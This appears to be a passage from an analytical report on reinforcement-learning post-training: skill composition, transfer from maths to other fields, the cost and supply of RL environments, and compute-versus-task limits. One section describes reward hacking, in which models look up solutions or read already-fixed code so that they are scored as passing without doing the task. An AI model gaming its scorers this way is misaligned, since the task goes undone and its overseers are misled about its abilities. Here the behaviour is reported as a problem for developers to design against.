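In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate maths skills often scored above 69 per cent on each but mostly failed on problems that needed two together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL could take a model from solving chains of two sub-problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples before RL. Without them, RL brought no improvement even though the model had each skill.

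After some practice at combining skills, models seem able to handle combinations they were not trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these two-part problems scored 69 per cent on three-part ones, compared with 40 per cent after RL on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found similar transfer in a number puzzle. Models solved larger puzzles than those in training and built unfamiliar kinds of solution, though some kinds stayed difficult.

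*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Developers probably don't need to cover every pair of skills, but they do need multi-step tasks, which take more compute per rollout and more work to build.

### From maths to other fields

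In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on transfer between fields. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on maths problems alone, once with RL and once by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Base | RL on maths | Imitation on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
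| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

RL on maths improved performance in every other field in the table, while imitation training reduced it in several. In the same paper's survey of more than 20 open models, RL-trained models also transferred better than imitation-trained ones.

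The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in maths, and get 80 per cent for the RL model. Most of this comes from the planning test, where the base model scored so low that it probably wasn't answering in the expected form. Without that test, the figure is about 15 per cent. In percentage points, the RL model gained 26 on average across four maths tests and 9.5 across science, programming and medicine. Neither ratio is t, but they suggest that full carry-over from maths is unlikely.

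Gains probably carry over even less to tasks whose results are hard to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites work in which reasoning learned through RL helped much less with general question answering than with checkable problems. METR similarly found that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

Developers can try to train on such tasks directly. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning that makes a known good answer more probable, so no program has to mark the answer right or wrong. In models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the reasoning stayed long and varied, while an earlier method's reasoning became repetitive. This makes RL possible on more kinds of tasks, but people still have to supply the good answers.

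### How developers get environments

If gains carry over only partly, developers need environments for many kinds of work. They can produce some programming tasks almost automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, describes a public pipeline that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the fix. It accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the proposed changes. Developers can make more by having a model put bugs into working code. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

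Training a model to do office work requires more development work, because the model needs a copy of the software to practise on. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI has bought hundreds. They counted more than 35 companies that sell reinforcement learning environments.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI about the market for reinforcement learning environments. A high-quality copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, though complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. These prices date from around the start of 2026.

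AI companies still spend much less on environments than on compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was expected to cost about $19 billion. The interviewees said that maintaining quality while making more tasks was the harder problem. Experts aren't especially hard to find, but someone has to manage them and check their work. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to call them a bottleneck, though a researcher at an AI developer also complained of many useless, buggy website copies.

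The difficulty of training tasks matters as much as their quality. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2 to 3 per cent of its attempts at a task, and one suggested dropping a task once success reached about 70 per cent. Each task is therefore useful only for a while, and the model needs new ones as it improves. Gaps in difficulty between tasks also waste compute. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a large jump between difficulty levels leads to a long period with almost no reward before the next level becomes learnable.

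### When the scoring is wrong

A model may score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may look up the solution or read a later version of the code that already contains the fix. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said it takes many rounds of revision to close these loopholes in an environment.

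Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 3 of 100 rollouts and cheats successfully in another 3. The scorer gives all six a reward of 1, so half of the rewarded examples teach cheating. If the cheat is easier to repeat, it will soon replace the honest method. More compute then makes the problem worse, so a forecast that counts all RL FLOP as progress will be too optimistic wherever scorers are unreliable.

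### When tasks run out before compute

A developer can use only as much RL compute as its tasks can absorb:

usable RL compute = number of tasks × useful compute per task

Useful compute per task depends on how long the rollouts are and how often the model can repeat a task before it overfits. The table assumes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL on a model with 100 billion active parameters, with 25 repetitions of each task and 16 rollouts per repetition. Tan and colleagues found that 25 repetitions did no harm. At $2 per chip-hour and 10 per cent of peak throughput, that compute costs about $280 million.

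| Tokens per rollout | Useful FLOP per task | Tasks needed | Cost at $200 to $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 16 million | $3 billion to $31 billion |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 million | $310 million to $3.1 billion |
| 1 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | 160,000 | $31 million to $310 million |

Developers would run out of short tasks long before they ran out of compute, unless they could make the tasks for far less than $200 each, as they can in maths. But according to a founder interviewed by Barber and Denain, training on maths tasks carries over less well to other abilities. Each long task uses much more compute, but long tasks also tend to cost more to make. At $20,000 each, 160,000 of them would cost about $3 billion, over ten times as much as the compute. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task. At the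 same rates, that buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is close to the figure in the last row.

Developers can get more training out of a fixed set of tasks by running more rollouts, but the small gains in *BroRL* suggest that this soon stops helping much. Combining tasks, as *Composition-RL* does, looks more promising.

The supply of training tasks matters most if reinforcement learning gains carry over little to other kinds of work. In the extreme case of 1,000 separate kinds of work, the compute requirement rises 500-fold, which takes two and a half years to reach if compute grows twelvefold a year. The number of tasks needed rises 1,000-fold, which takes ten years to reach if task output doubles each year and five if it quadruples. Better algorithms might reduce the number of tasks needed, but a forecast based only on FLOP could still be several years too early.

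For work in the physical world, the number of attempts may limit reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes at least several hours. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $64,000, compared with Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for compute. Sufficiently accurate simulators can replace some experiments, and AI systems may take over much of the building of software environments. The supply of tasks would then grow with compute, at least for work that a program can score reliably.
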